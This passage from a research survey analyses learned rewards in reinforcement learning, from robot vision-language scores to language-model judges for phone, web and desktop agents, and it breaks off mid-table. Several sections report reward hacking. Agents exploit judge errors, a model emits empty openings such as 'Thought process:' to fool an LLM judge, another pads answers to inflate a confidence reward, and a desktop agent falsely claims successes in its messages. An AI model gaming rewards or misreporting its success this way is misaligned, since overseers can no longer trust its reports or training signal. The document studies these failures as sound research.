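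Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination beats either method used individually. Their published curves, however, compare only the novelty bonus with the combination. There is no curve for the language model's ratings without the bonus, so the experiment cannot show what the bonus adds to them. It can only show what the ratings add to the bonus, and the evidence for that is weak. Each version had three runs, with these approximate rewards:

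| Run | Novelty bonus | Novelty bonus and language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.6 | Below 0.2, often near 0 |
| 2 | Near 0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Quadros and colleagues report average scores across runs of 0.2 to 0.3 for the bonus alone and 0.3 to 0.4 for the combination. But the best run used only the bonus, and each version had one run that learned almost nothing. Averaging the midpoints of the ranges in the table gives about 0.3 for both. With so much variation, three more runs could reverse the result.

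The language model's reward in DoorKey has the same weakness as the scores in KeyChest. The program stores each rating and reuses it whenever the same list of objects appears, so an agent facing the door can collect the same rating repeatedly. Quadros and colleagues suspect that their failed run with the combination was stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. Standing in front of a highly rated object would be such a strategy, but they don't report what the agent was doing.

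*What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies an exploration bonus to agents that are vision-language models. In its method, *GLANCE*, the agent describes what it expects to see next before it acts. The program compares the internal representation of that prediction with the picture that follows, and gives the agent a bonus for the difference in addition to the task reward. The bonus measures surprise, not usefulness, so it does not replace a judgement about which surprises are useful.

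*Prompt-Driven Exploration* changes the agent's instructions instead of adding a bonus. Small random changes to a robot's movements usually produce an attempt much like the last one, whereas a different instruction can change the whole attempt. Useful instructions are hard to find when the policy almost never succeeds, because nearly all instructions then get the same reward. The method therefore uses what happened in the attempts, as well as their rewards, to improve the instructions.

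## Do learned rewards work better as an aid to a task reward than as its replacement?

Early learned rewards, which mostly measured similarity between pictures and text, worked better as an aid to a task reward than as its replacement. But adding them could make an agent perform worse than it did with the task reward alone. Agents have since learned from newer scoring models without any task reward.

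### Using the scores only in early training

In 2023, Adeniji and colleagues argued that scores from vision-language models were too noisy to replace a task reward but good enough to guide exploration before the agent trains on one. Mistakes in the scores matter less at that stage, because the agent only has to learn varied behaviour that makes later learning faster. Training on the task reward can then correct errors caused by the scores.

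Adeniji and colleagues plotted the scores of three models over episodes in which an expert completed a task from RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The models were R3M, CLIP and a video model called InternVideo. They used CLIP to measure change since the start of the episode. A good progress score should rise steadily as the expert approaches the goal. All three scores jumped up and down, though R3M's followed the expert's progress best. They concluded that training on such a score was unlikely to lead to a stable solution.

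The plots make this plausible but don't prove it. An agent learns from the sum of many scores, so random jumps around a rising trend can average out. The learned reward in *RL-VLM-F* also dipped during a perfect demonstration, yet agents learned from it. A pose that consistently scores too high does more damage, and an expert may never pass through it. Adeniji and colleagues did not report how often an agent trained only on the scores completed a task.

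LAMP (Language Reward Modulated Pretraining) starts in a simulated room that changes with every episode. The program puts random objects on a table and usually covers the table, walls and floor with textures taken from videos of daily life. It then picks an object and an instruction, such as "Lift the mug with your hands". ChatGPT supplied many phrasings and synonyms for the instructions, some addressed to a person and others to a robot. The variety makes it harder for the agent to exploit a mistake in the score for any one sentence.

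The policy receives the instruction along with the camera pictures, and R3M scores each picture against it. The agent's reward is

$$r=0.9\,r^{\text{bonus}}+0.1\,r^{\text{R3M}}$$

where the bonus comes from Plan2Explore, the method that rewards disagreement between predictions. The weights stay fixed, unlike those in *SENSEI*.

After 100,000 steps, LAMP drops both rewards. The researchers choose an instruction that roughly fits the new task and continue training on a hand-written dense reward, which a program calculates from the objects' exact positions. Someone therefore still has to write a detailed reward for every task.

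The tasks included picking up a cup, pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan, with three runs per method. Agents that had trained with LAMP consistently learned faster than agents starting from scratch. They also did as well as or better than agents that had practised with Plan2Explore alone, which is a fairer comparison because both groups had early practice.

### How much the words mattered

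Adeniji and colleagues also varied the weights of the R3M score, which draws on knowledge from videos, and the exploration bonus. Agents that practised with only the R3M score later learned about as well as agents that practised with only the exploration bonus, and agents that practised with a mixture of the two learned best.

A second experiment tested whether the instructions had to make sense. On the cup task, instructions that combined relevant verbs with varied object names worked best. Instructions with irrelevant verbs, or with objects not on the table, made only a moderate difference. The researchers then replaced the instructions with lines from Shakespeare, such as "Tush, tush, 'twill not appear."

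Without the exploration bonus, agents that had practised with Shakespeare learned to pick up the cup about as well as agents that had practised with relevant instructions. With the bonus, the agents that had practised with relevant instructions did far better, because adding the bonus to the Shakespeare reward made later learning much worse.

A line from *Hamlet* used as the instruction may still produce a useful reward because R3M learned to give higher scores to later moments in a video. It may therefore score a picture higher when something on the table has visibly changed, whatever the instruction. Moving objects is good practice for picking up a cup. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result suggests that the instruction's meaning contributed little when the agent had only the learned reward.

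Adeniji and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the instructions became important with the bonus because the agent then explored more widely and needed a relevant reward to focus on. This explains why relevant instructions helped, but it doesn't fully explain why the Shakespeare text did so badly with the bonus, since the bonus alone prepared the agent well. With one task and three runs per method, chance may have affected the results.

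All these comparisons measure how fast agents learned after the task reward was switched on. An agent can benefit from early training without having followed any instructions, for example because its world model already predicts how the arm moves. Adeniji and colleagues mention that varied rewards may simply have taught the agent a better internal representation. They also tracked how well agents reached and grasped objects during early training. LAMP agents improved, and agents trained with random network distillation did worst, but the researchers call the measure noisy.

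### Rewarding goals that a language model suggests

The meaning of the words has a more direct effect in ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a method from *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). A language model suggests what to do, and the agent earns a reward for doing it. (The ELLM- scoring model that Huang and colleagues tested is named after this method.)

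In Crafter, a program describes the agent's surroundings and possessions in text, for example "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond." The language model Codex receives this text and a list of verbs, and suggests goals such as "drink water" or "attack cow". After the agent acts, another text, c, describes what it did. A smaller language model, E, turns c and each suggestion gᵢ into embeddings, and the reward is

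$$r=\begin{cases}\max_i \cos\big(E(c),E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program removes suggestions the agent has already carried out in the same episode. Without this rule, agents kept repeating a few easy goals, much like *Motif* agents without the message count.

Without any task reward, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode, averaged over five runs. Agents that a program rewarded only for valid goals unlocked about 9, and agents with novelty rewards unlocked fewer than 3. One novelty reward was given once per episode for each combination of verb and object, including nonsense such as drinking a tree. Since those agents also did poorly, ELLM's gain over novelty rewards came largely from the language model's suggestions and not from rewarding each goal only once.

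But Du and colleagues gave the agent a lot of help. Each action was a phrase such as "chop tree", so the agent never had to learn the movements involved. The researchers had replaced the game's all-purpose "do" command with verb–object pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. This made choosing an action harder, but it also made the useful actions resemble what a language model would suggest. They also weakened the monsters and reduced the materials needed for the crafting table, although the methods ranked the same without these two changes.

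Agents earned rewards for 10 sensible actions, and the examples in the prompt included 6 of them. A different prompt with only two example suggestions lowered the share of rewarded goals that were sensible from 66.5% to 44.4%, but agents explored about as well. Missing suggestions can do more lasting harm. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the agent had no incentive to make one.

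The descriptions came from the simulator and were always correct. Du and colleagues also trained a captioning model on 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The model missed 11% of achievements on average and often led to rewards for the wrong ones. For example, chopping a tree could also count as chopping grass. Agents did worse with the model than with the simulator's descriptions, but still fairly well. The model only described actions that the game had registered as successful, which ruled out many false positives.

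### Moving from one reward to the other

When Du and colleagues switched the Crafter agents to a task reward and continued training, the agents often forgot what they had learned, even how to walk and use objects. This happened after every kind of early training, including training on the program's correct rewards. The researchers think the agents had come to expect frequent rewards. Under a sparse task reward, their usual actions earned much less than expected, so training made those actions less likely.

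It worked better to train a new agent on the task reward and let the old policy choose half of the exploratory actions that would otherwise be random. Agents trained this way with ELLM were the only ones to have some success on every task, such as placing a crafting table or planting two saplings in a row. The best version also received a list of the steps required for each task.

In the second environment, Housekeep, a simulated robot tidies a room with five misplaced objects. The robot can move, turn, look up or down, and pick up or place objects. A version of GPT-3 classifies whether each object belongs in each location. The hidden task reward counts placements that are correct according to a survey of people.

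| Room | Correct places recognised | Wrong places recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

In three of the four rooms, ELLM agents put more objects in the right places during early training than agents with other exploration rewards did. The advantage was largest in the first two rooms, where the language model identified most of the correct places. Continuing training with the task reward also went more smoothly than in Crafter, because the suggested placements were similar to the correct ones.

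These results support early training on learned rewards, but they are also evidence that learned rewards can replace a task reward, because the Crafter agents unlocked their achievements and the Housekeep agents tidied their rooms before receiving any task reward. Both methods relied on exact text descriptions from a simulator, which a real robot would not have.

### Adding the scores to a sparse reward

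A learned reward can also supplement a sparse task reward throughout training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, add the two together:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\rho\,r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

The second term is the cosine similarity between the picture and the instruction, and its weight ρ is 0.05. The scores come from LIV, a vision-language model developed for robotics.

The plain scores misled agents in ways that resemble the failures described earlier. When told to close a window, the arm moved near the window but never touched the handle. When told to open a door, it moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open, again without touching the handle.

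A weight as low as 0.05 doesn't prevent this. Until the agent first succeeds, the task reward is the same everywhere, so only the learned reward distinguishes one state from another, however small its weight. The weight starts to matter after the first success. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from the task reward at every step, so an agent that hovers at a score of 0.8 receives −1 + 0.04 = −0.96 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth −96. Completing the task is then far better, but an agent that is stuck may never discover this.

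FuRL adds two remedies. One is a second agent that learns only from the task reward. Within each episode, the two agents take turns controlling the arm for 50 to 200 steps at a time, and both learn from all the steps. The second agent can therefore move the arm away from a pose that the original agent would never leave. Once they have collected enough examples of success, the original agent continues alone.

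The second remedy corrects the scores. Fu and colleagues leave the vision-language model unchanged but add a small trainable network to each of its two encoders. These networks learn from pairs of pictures by minimising

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;r^{\text{VLM}}(o^{-})-r^{\text{VLM}}(o^{+})+\delta\big)$$

where o⁺ should score higher than o⁻ by at least the margin δ, which is 0.1. If o⁺ scores 0.35 and o⁻ scores 0.30, the loss is 0.05, and training widens the gap. Pictures from successful attempts should outscore pictures from failures, and within a successful attempt, later pictures should outscore earlier ones. Before the first success, the system ranks pictures by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

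The tests used ten Meta-World tasks with five runs each. The table shows success rates after a million steps.

| Reward | Open drawer | Open window | Press button | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse task reward | 20% | 80% | 0% | 37% |
| Similarity score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of both | 0% | 40% | 0% | 28% |
| Sum, with second agent | 40% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| FuRL | 80% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

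The similarity score failed on every task as the only reward, and adding it to the task reward lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. With CLIP instead of LIV, the combined reward reached 38%, about the same as the task reward alone. The full method doubled the success rate of the task reward, but its lead was smaller when the goal moved between episodes, at 65% to 50%. No method learned to insert a peg or to pick up a puck and carry it to a goal. Both tasks require the arm to grasp an object first, so the agents never had a success to learn from.

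Much of the improvement came from the task reward, which determines which attempts count as successes when the system corrects the scores. Fu and colleagues also tested a version without the vision-language model's pretrained representation. It did worse than the full method but better than an agent with only the task reward, so the second agent and the corrections helped even without pretraining.

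The instruction had more influence than in LAMP. On the button and drawer tasks, agents usually did poorly when the instruction was just "None", and learned faster with a detailed one such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer." The two results are compatible because a score that responds to almost any visible change may be enough for general practice, while learning to open a drawer requires a score that favours open drawers.

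### Making the score follow progress

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also add similarity scores to a sparse task reward, but try to correct them before training starts. They found that CLIP's embeddings of Meta-World pictures clustered by camera angle rather than by task, so an agent could change its score considerably without making progress.

To fix this, they fine-tuned CLIP on 500 pictures of simulated scenes from several angles. One encoder learned to represent the scene and another the viewpoint. A third network had to reconstruct a picture from the scene code of one picture and the viewpoint code of another. It could succeed only if the scene code contained the objects' positions but not the camera angle. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the scene encoder.

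They also divide each task into stages, such as moving to a button and then pressing it, with an instruction and a goal picture for each. Let **d** be the difference between the embeddings of the stage's goal picture and starting picture, and **x** the change in the embedding so far. The method replaces **x** with

$$\mathbf{x}'=\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}$$

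This resembles the projection that Rocamonde and colleagues used, except that the line runs between two pictures. It preserves movement along the line from start to goal and shrinks movement in other directions. With α at 0.9, a change of 0.5 towards the goal stays at 0.5, while a sideways change of 0.4 shrinks to 0.04. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the score rise with progress under certain conditions. One condition is that progress on the task moves the embedding along the line on average. This condition can fail when a necessary step looks unlike the goal, so they use stages.

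The last step is a soft threshold θ, which turns the similarity s into the reward

$$r^{\text{VLM}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(s-\theta)}}$$

where κ determines how sharply the reward rises. If κ is 50, a similarity 0.1 below the threshold gives a reward of about 0.007, and one 0.1 above it gives about 0.993. Zhou and colleagues set θ from the scores of the agent's first 10,000 steps, so that most of them fall below it. BiMI's threshold comes from successful recordings and limits missed successes. This one comes from a beginner's play, which is nearly all failure, so it limits false positives, at least early in training.

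In eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, *MARVL* agents learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with FuRL. *MARVL* agents matched those trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and did better at pushing an object and opening a door. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed. Leaving out either the projection or the stages slowed learning but did not change the final success rate.

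*MARVL* agents always had the sparse task reward as well, so their lead over agents trained on the dense reward doesn't show that the learned reward could have trained them alone. They also depended on goal pictures, which the researchers chose by hand for the main tests. When a language model divided the task and an image generator drew the goals, agents did about as well or better, though results varied more between runs. All the tests were in simulation.

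### How the argument has held up

The 0% in Fu and colleagues' experiments is for similarity scores, which are among the weakest learned rewards. When Chen and colleagues also tested agents on the drawer task without a task reward, one of three runs learned to open the drawer with CLIP similarity, and all three did with a reward based on a model's preferences. The drawer was probably easier to open by chance in Chen and colleagues' setup, because a sparse task reward also worked in all three runs there, compared with one in five for Fu and colleagues.

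Their Minecraft tests are harder and compare the learned reward directly with hand-written ones:

| Task | Learned reward alone | Hand-written dense reward | Sparse task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 58% | 15% |

The learned reward was clearly better than the dense reward on one task and clearly worse on another. On the other two tasks, the differences were small given that there were only three runs. The learned reward was at least as good as the sparse reward on all four tasks, so an accurate enough score can replace a task reward that is hard to learn from.

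Adeniji and colleagues were right about the scores available to them, but not about learned rewards in general. Schroeder and colleagues later found that robots starting from a random policy could learn 24 of 40 tasks from SOLE-R1's scores alone. A task reward might have helped with the other 16, but they did not test the two together.

Learned rewards can also supplement demonstrations. In *Large Reward Models*, a model's progress scores determine how strongly a real robot's policy imitates each piece of recorded behaviour. Over 60 attempts per task, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer and from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling a tissue out of a box. When the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL supplied the scores, the success rate reached 95% on the tissue task but fell to 18.3% on the drawer task, so poor scores can do harm even when a robot learns from demonstrations.

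A sparse task reward can still reveal when a learned reward gives undeserved high scores, but only if the agent sometimes succeeds and the success check is correct, unlike the one the hallucinating NetHack agent exploited. Where a reliable check is easy to write, as in many simulators, there is little reason to leave out the task reward. On a real robot, checking for success may require someone to watch every attempt or install a sensor for each task, which is the work learned rewards were meant to save.

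## Does the answer change when the agent is itself a language model?

Language-model agents have learned to use phones, websites and desktop software with another model's judgement as their only reward. They can usually complete some tasks before training starts, so the reward has good behaviour to reinforce from the beginning. That competence also makes the results harder to interpret, because some language models improve even when their reward carries no information.

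### What a capable start changes

At each step, such an agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and generates text that names an action, such as tapping a button or typing a search. The reward for a language model usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. This sparse reward is less of an obstacle here because a language-model agent may succeed within a few dozen tries.

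Many recent systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Attempt i, with reward R_i, receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that task. In a group of 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96% for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, but 0.6% for an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

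Many systems also subtract a penalty for leaving the original policy π₀. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. If successes earn 1 and failures 0, the formula from *CriticHack* for the best policy under such a penalty turns a success rate of p into

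$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time can reach 45%, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can reach only 0.07%. The penalty helps a language model keep its ability to read a screen and write valid commands. An agent that starts out random has no such ability to keep, so the penalty would only hold it close to random behaviour.

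### Phones and websites

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter agent to operate Android phones, starting from a model that had already learned from human demonstrations of phone use. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each attempt had fulfilled its instruction, such as searching an online shop for a product and selecting the first result. The agent received a reward of 1 if Gemini judged the attempt successful and 0 otherwise. After about 1,500 attempts, its success rate on shopping tasks had risen from 17.7% to 67.2%. On general tasks, it rose from 14.6% to 71.9%.

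The judge that gave the rewards also produced these success rates, so an agent that had learned to exploit its errors would have appeared to improve. Bai and colleagues therefore had people check the attempts. For almost every agent, the judge's success rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate people found. But similar overall rates can hide mistakes, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. The rewards also involved some human input, since the judge's prompt included example attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures.

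The training method gave more weight to unexpected successes. A network estimated how likely the agent was to fulfil each instruction, and the program subtracted this estimate from the reward. A success therefore counted for 0.9 when the estimate was 10%, but only 0.1 when it was 90%. A simpler method, which imitated all attempts the judge had accepted, reached 57.8% on the shopping tasks.

A judge that needs no task-specific program also lets training continue as websites change. Bai and colleagues trained an agent for three days. Over the following week, a frozen copy gradually got worse, while a copy that kept training on the judge's rewards did not. *Digi-Q* (2025), a successor, learns from stored attempts which actions lead to success, so it needs less live practice. It reports a 21.2% improvement over the best earlier method on phone tasks.

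Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, also automated the choice of practice tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, invented tasks for a website, sometimes from the site's name alone. The same model then judged whether each attempt had succeeded, using the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer. The agent learned by imitating its own successes.

This method needs successes to imitate, but the original agent, LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters, had none. It scored 0% on both WebVoyager, which uses live websites, and WebArena Easy, which uses copies of websites. The researchers first trained it on Claude's demonstrations from 85 other websites, which raised its scores to 14.9% and 18.0%. Practice with the judge's rewards then raised them to 22.3% and 24.6%. The WebArena result is better evidence because programs checked those tasks, while Claude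 itself scored the ones in WebVoyager.

In WebVoyager, Claude disagreed with people about 8.6% of individual attempts, but the overall success rates it gave differed from theirs by only 1.7 percentage points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

A model can be a useful judge without being good at the task. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks itself, but the agent still improved from 18.0% to 23.1% when Qwen2-VL-7B replaced Claude in both roles.

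More detailed judgements worked less well. When Claude judged every step, it approved too many of them, and the agent ended up performing worse than it had at the start. When Claude instead wrote programs to check the results, the programs often looked for web addresses that did not exist, so most tasks became impossible to pass.

### Desktop software

The gains on desktop software were smaller at first. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also used invented tasks and a judge, this time to train UI-TARS, an agent with 7 billion parameters. On OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks whose results a program checks, training on the invented tasks raised the agent's success rate from 17.7% to 18.2%, which is within the variation between test runs. The rate rose to 20.2% after a second stage, in which the agent practised on the test tasks themselves with rewards from the judge.

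The overall rate combines two opposite changes. On possible tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent should report them as such. The published averages imply that it recognised about 90% of these before training but only 70% afterwards. As one explanation, Yang and colleagues suggest that undeserved rewards made the agent overconfident.

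They also varied what the judge received, and measured the effect on a subset of everyday tasks:

| Basis of the judge's verdict | Rewarded attempts that were successful | Successes that earned a reward | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's messages | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, several verdicts combined | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

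In its messages, the agent sometimes claimed a success that had not happened, which misled the judge. In the main experiments, the agent earned a reward only if all four of the judge's verdicts agreed on success. Training with the strictest judge in the table produced the best agent, although that judge missed almost half of the successes. This fits the earlier evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Nearly four in ten of the rewards that judge gave were still undeserved.

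Yang and colleagues also changed the penalty for moving away from the original policy. The usual GRPO penalty pulls each word's probability back towards its original value with a strength of π₀/π − 1. If training has reduced a probability from 0.5 to 0.005, the strength is 99, which can destabilise training. They used log(π₀/π) instead, which gives 4.6 in the same case. This raised the success rate on the everyday tasks from 26.1% to 27.2%.

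In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) achieved a larger gain with a specially trained judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 860 GPT-4o evaluations of attempts in Chrome. Of the OSWorld attempts that this judge accepted, 73.9% were successful, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 26.8% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Across five other desktop applications, the agent's success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. The judge labelled every step as helpful or harmful, so step-by-step judgement can work when the judge is accurate enough.

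Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge for tasks in the code editor VS Code. The agent's success rate fell from 13.0% to 10.1% with one training method and to 11.6% with another. With the trained judge, the same methods raised it to 23.2% and 34.8%. The percentages match 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the fall was from nine successes to seven or eight, which could be chance. It is much clearer that Qwen failed to improve the agent, since the trained judge led to 16 and 24 successes.

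### Written criteria and hidden evidence

A screenshot may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a general problem for judges that are given only a recording of the attempt, like those in *DigiRL* and *ZeroGUI*. *GSAR* (2026) tries to make judgements more reliable by using screen elements from known successful results as a reference.

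*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge gather further evidence. The judge first lists the criteria for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model can then operate the computer to check the unresolved criteria, in at most two rounds. The agent earns a reward only if the attempt satisfies every criterion.

Writing criteria did not make ordinary models reliable judges. Wang and colleagues prompted models ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 to follow this procedure. The models' verdicts matched those of programs that checked the actual outcome in only 68% to 70% of cases, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. For a task that required notes on every slide, GPT-5.4 called for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have proved failure.

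On the desktop tasks, a judge with 4 billion parameters that had been trained on true outcomes agreed with the true outcome in 74% of cases from screenshots alone, and in 82% when it could also have the computer inspected.

The effect on the agent was modest. Wang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent completed it at least once in four attempts. Their percentages correspond to 123 of 280 desktop tasks before training and 132 after training with this judge. An agent trained with the prompted version of the same judge solved 128, and one trained with *ZeroGUI*'s judge solved 127. Training with the trained judge also doesn't count as using learned rewards "alone" in the strictest sense, because the judge had learned from the programs that define success in OSWorld.

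For written answers, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) combines criteria into a weighted average:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is that criterion's weight. An answer that meets four minor criteria with a weight of 1 each but misses an essential one with a weight of 4 still earns 0.5. Under *VeriCUA*'s rule it would earn nothing.

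The table compares the five main experiments. Their success rates come from different tasks and are not comparable with each other.

| Work | Tasks | Before | After | Judge's accuracy | What the judge learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Shopping on a phone | 17.7% | 67.2% | Overall rates mostly within 3 points of people's | Human-labelled examples in the prompt |
| Zhou and colleagues | WebArena Easy | 18.0% | 24.6% | Disagreed with people on 8.6% of WebVoyager attempts | Prompt only |
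| Yang and colleagues | OSWorld | 17.7% | 20.2% | 61.5% of accepted attempts were successful | Prompt only |
| Sun and colleagues | Five desktop applications | 11.3% | 34.5% | 73.9% of accepted attempts were successful | GPT-4o's evaluations |
| Wang and colleagues | OSWorld, four attempts per task | 43.9% | 47.1% | Agreed with true outcomes in 81.4% of cases during training | Outcomes checked by programs |

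### When the score rises and quality falls

Training an agent for too long on an imperfect reward model's scores can make the agent worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models that follow written instructions. Having people rate every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They also used the large model to label training data for smaller reward models, then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

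Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that true quality, measured as the change from the start, roughly follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the strength of the penalty. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^{*})=\beta\,d^{*}$$

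For illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7, with a gain of about 1.36. It returns to its starting level at about 7.4 and keeps falling after that. A better reward model has a smaller β. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 4.5 and raises the gain to about 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more training before quality starts to fall.

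In these experiments, the penalty for moving away from the original policy mainly slowed that movement, so its effect resembled stopping training earlier. It did not improve true quality at a given distance from the original policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a penalty that compares the situations the original and trained policies reach instead of the actions they choose. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

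The computer-use agents may have stopped before reaching such a peak. Yang and colleagues trained for only one pass over each set of tasks, and Sun and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the gains had levelled off. Neither study tested what happens when an agent keeps training against the same judge for much longer.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some language models used as judges accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare a response with a correct reference answer. They sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. On some datasets, some models accepted such responses up to 80% of the time.

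The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed because the language model had learned to produce only short openings of this kind, which the judge kept rewarding. A language model already begins many of its answers with these phrases, so the reward only has to make them more common, whereas an untrained agent would have to find the trick by chance. The researchers made a judge much harder to fool by adding empty openings to its training data as examples of wrong answers. Robot scoring models also improved when their training included failures.

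### Rewarding the model's own confidence

A language model can also train on a reward computed from its own answers, without a separate judge. *TTRL* (2025) has a model answer the same mathematics problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that reaches that answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

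Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 40% of attempts and three different wrong answers in 30%, 20% and 10%. Training can push the correct answer's share towards 100% because it is the most common answer. But if the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, the same training makes the wrong answer more common and eventually eliminates the correct one. The reward makes the model more consistent, which helps only where its most common answer was already right.

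*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's confidence as the reward instead. The reward rises as the model's next-word predictions move further from an even spread over all possible words. Models trained this way did about as well on mathematics as models trained with correct answers, and better on some programming tasks. But when a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, the model in training learned to add an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the confidence score while accuracy collapsed.

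Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can fail in a similar way over longer training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models trained this way at first improved about as much as models trained with correct answers, but their accuracy later collapsed. A model can earn the full reward without solving any problems if it gives the same answer to all of them, because that answer is then always its most common one.

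Even random rewards can help some models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward during training | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Random rewards favour no answer over another, but the part of the GRPO algorithm that limits the size of each update tends to strengthen behaviour that is already common. This model often wrote code to work through problems, and it was more accurate when it did. During training, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models lacked this helpful behaviour and gained little or nothing from random rewards.

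*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the further explanation that Qwen2.5 models had probably seen the MATH-500 problems before. The models could often complete the problems from their opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

An agent's improvement under a learned reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught it anything. A control group trained on random rewards would help show whether it did. The computer-use studies are a partial substitute, because they trained the same agent with different judges. In VS Code, the agent did not improve with the weak judge but improved a lot with the accurate one, so the judge's verdicts clearly mattered there, though perhaps mainly by selecting from what the agent could already do.

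### Does a capable agent still need help with exploration?

Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested a novelty bonus in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Their agent answers questions by searching ten paragraphs. The hardest questions require two linked searches, for example to find the director of a film and then the director's nationality. The agent earned a task reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched the correct one, so the reward did not depend on a model's judgement. With the bonus, it earned an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved.

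The table shows the share of the hardest questions that each agent answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Agent | Training steps | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 77% |
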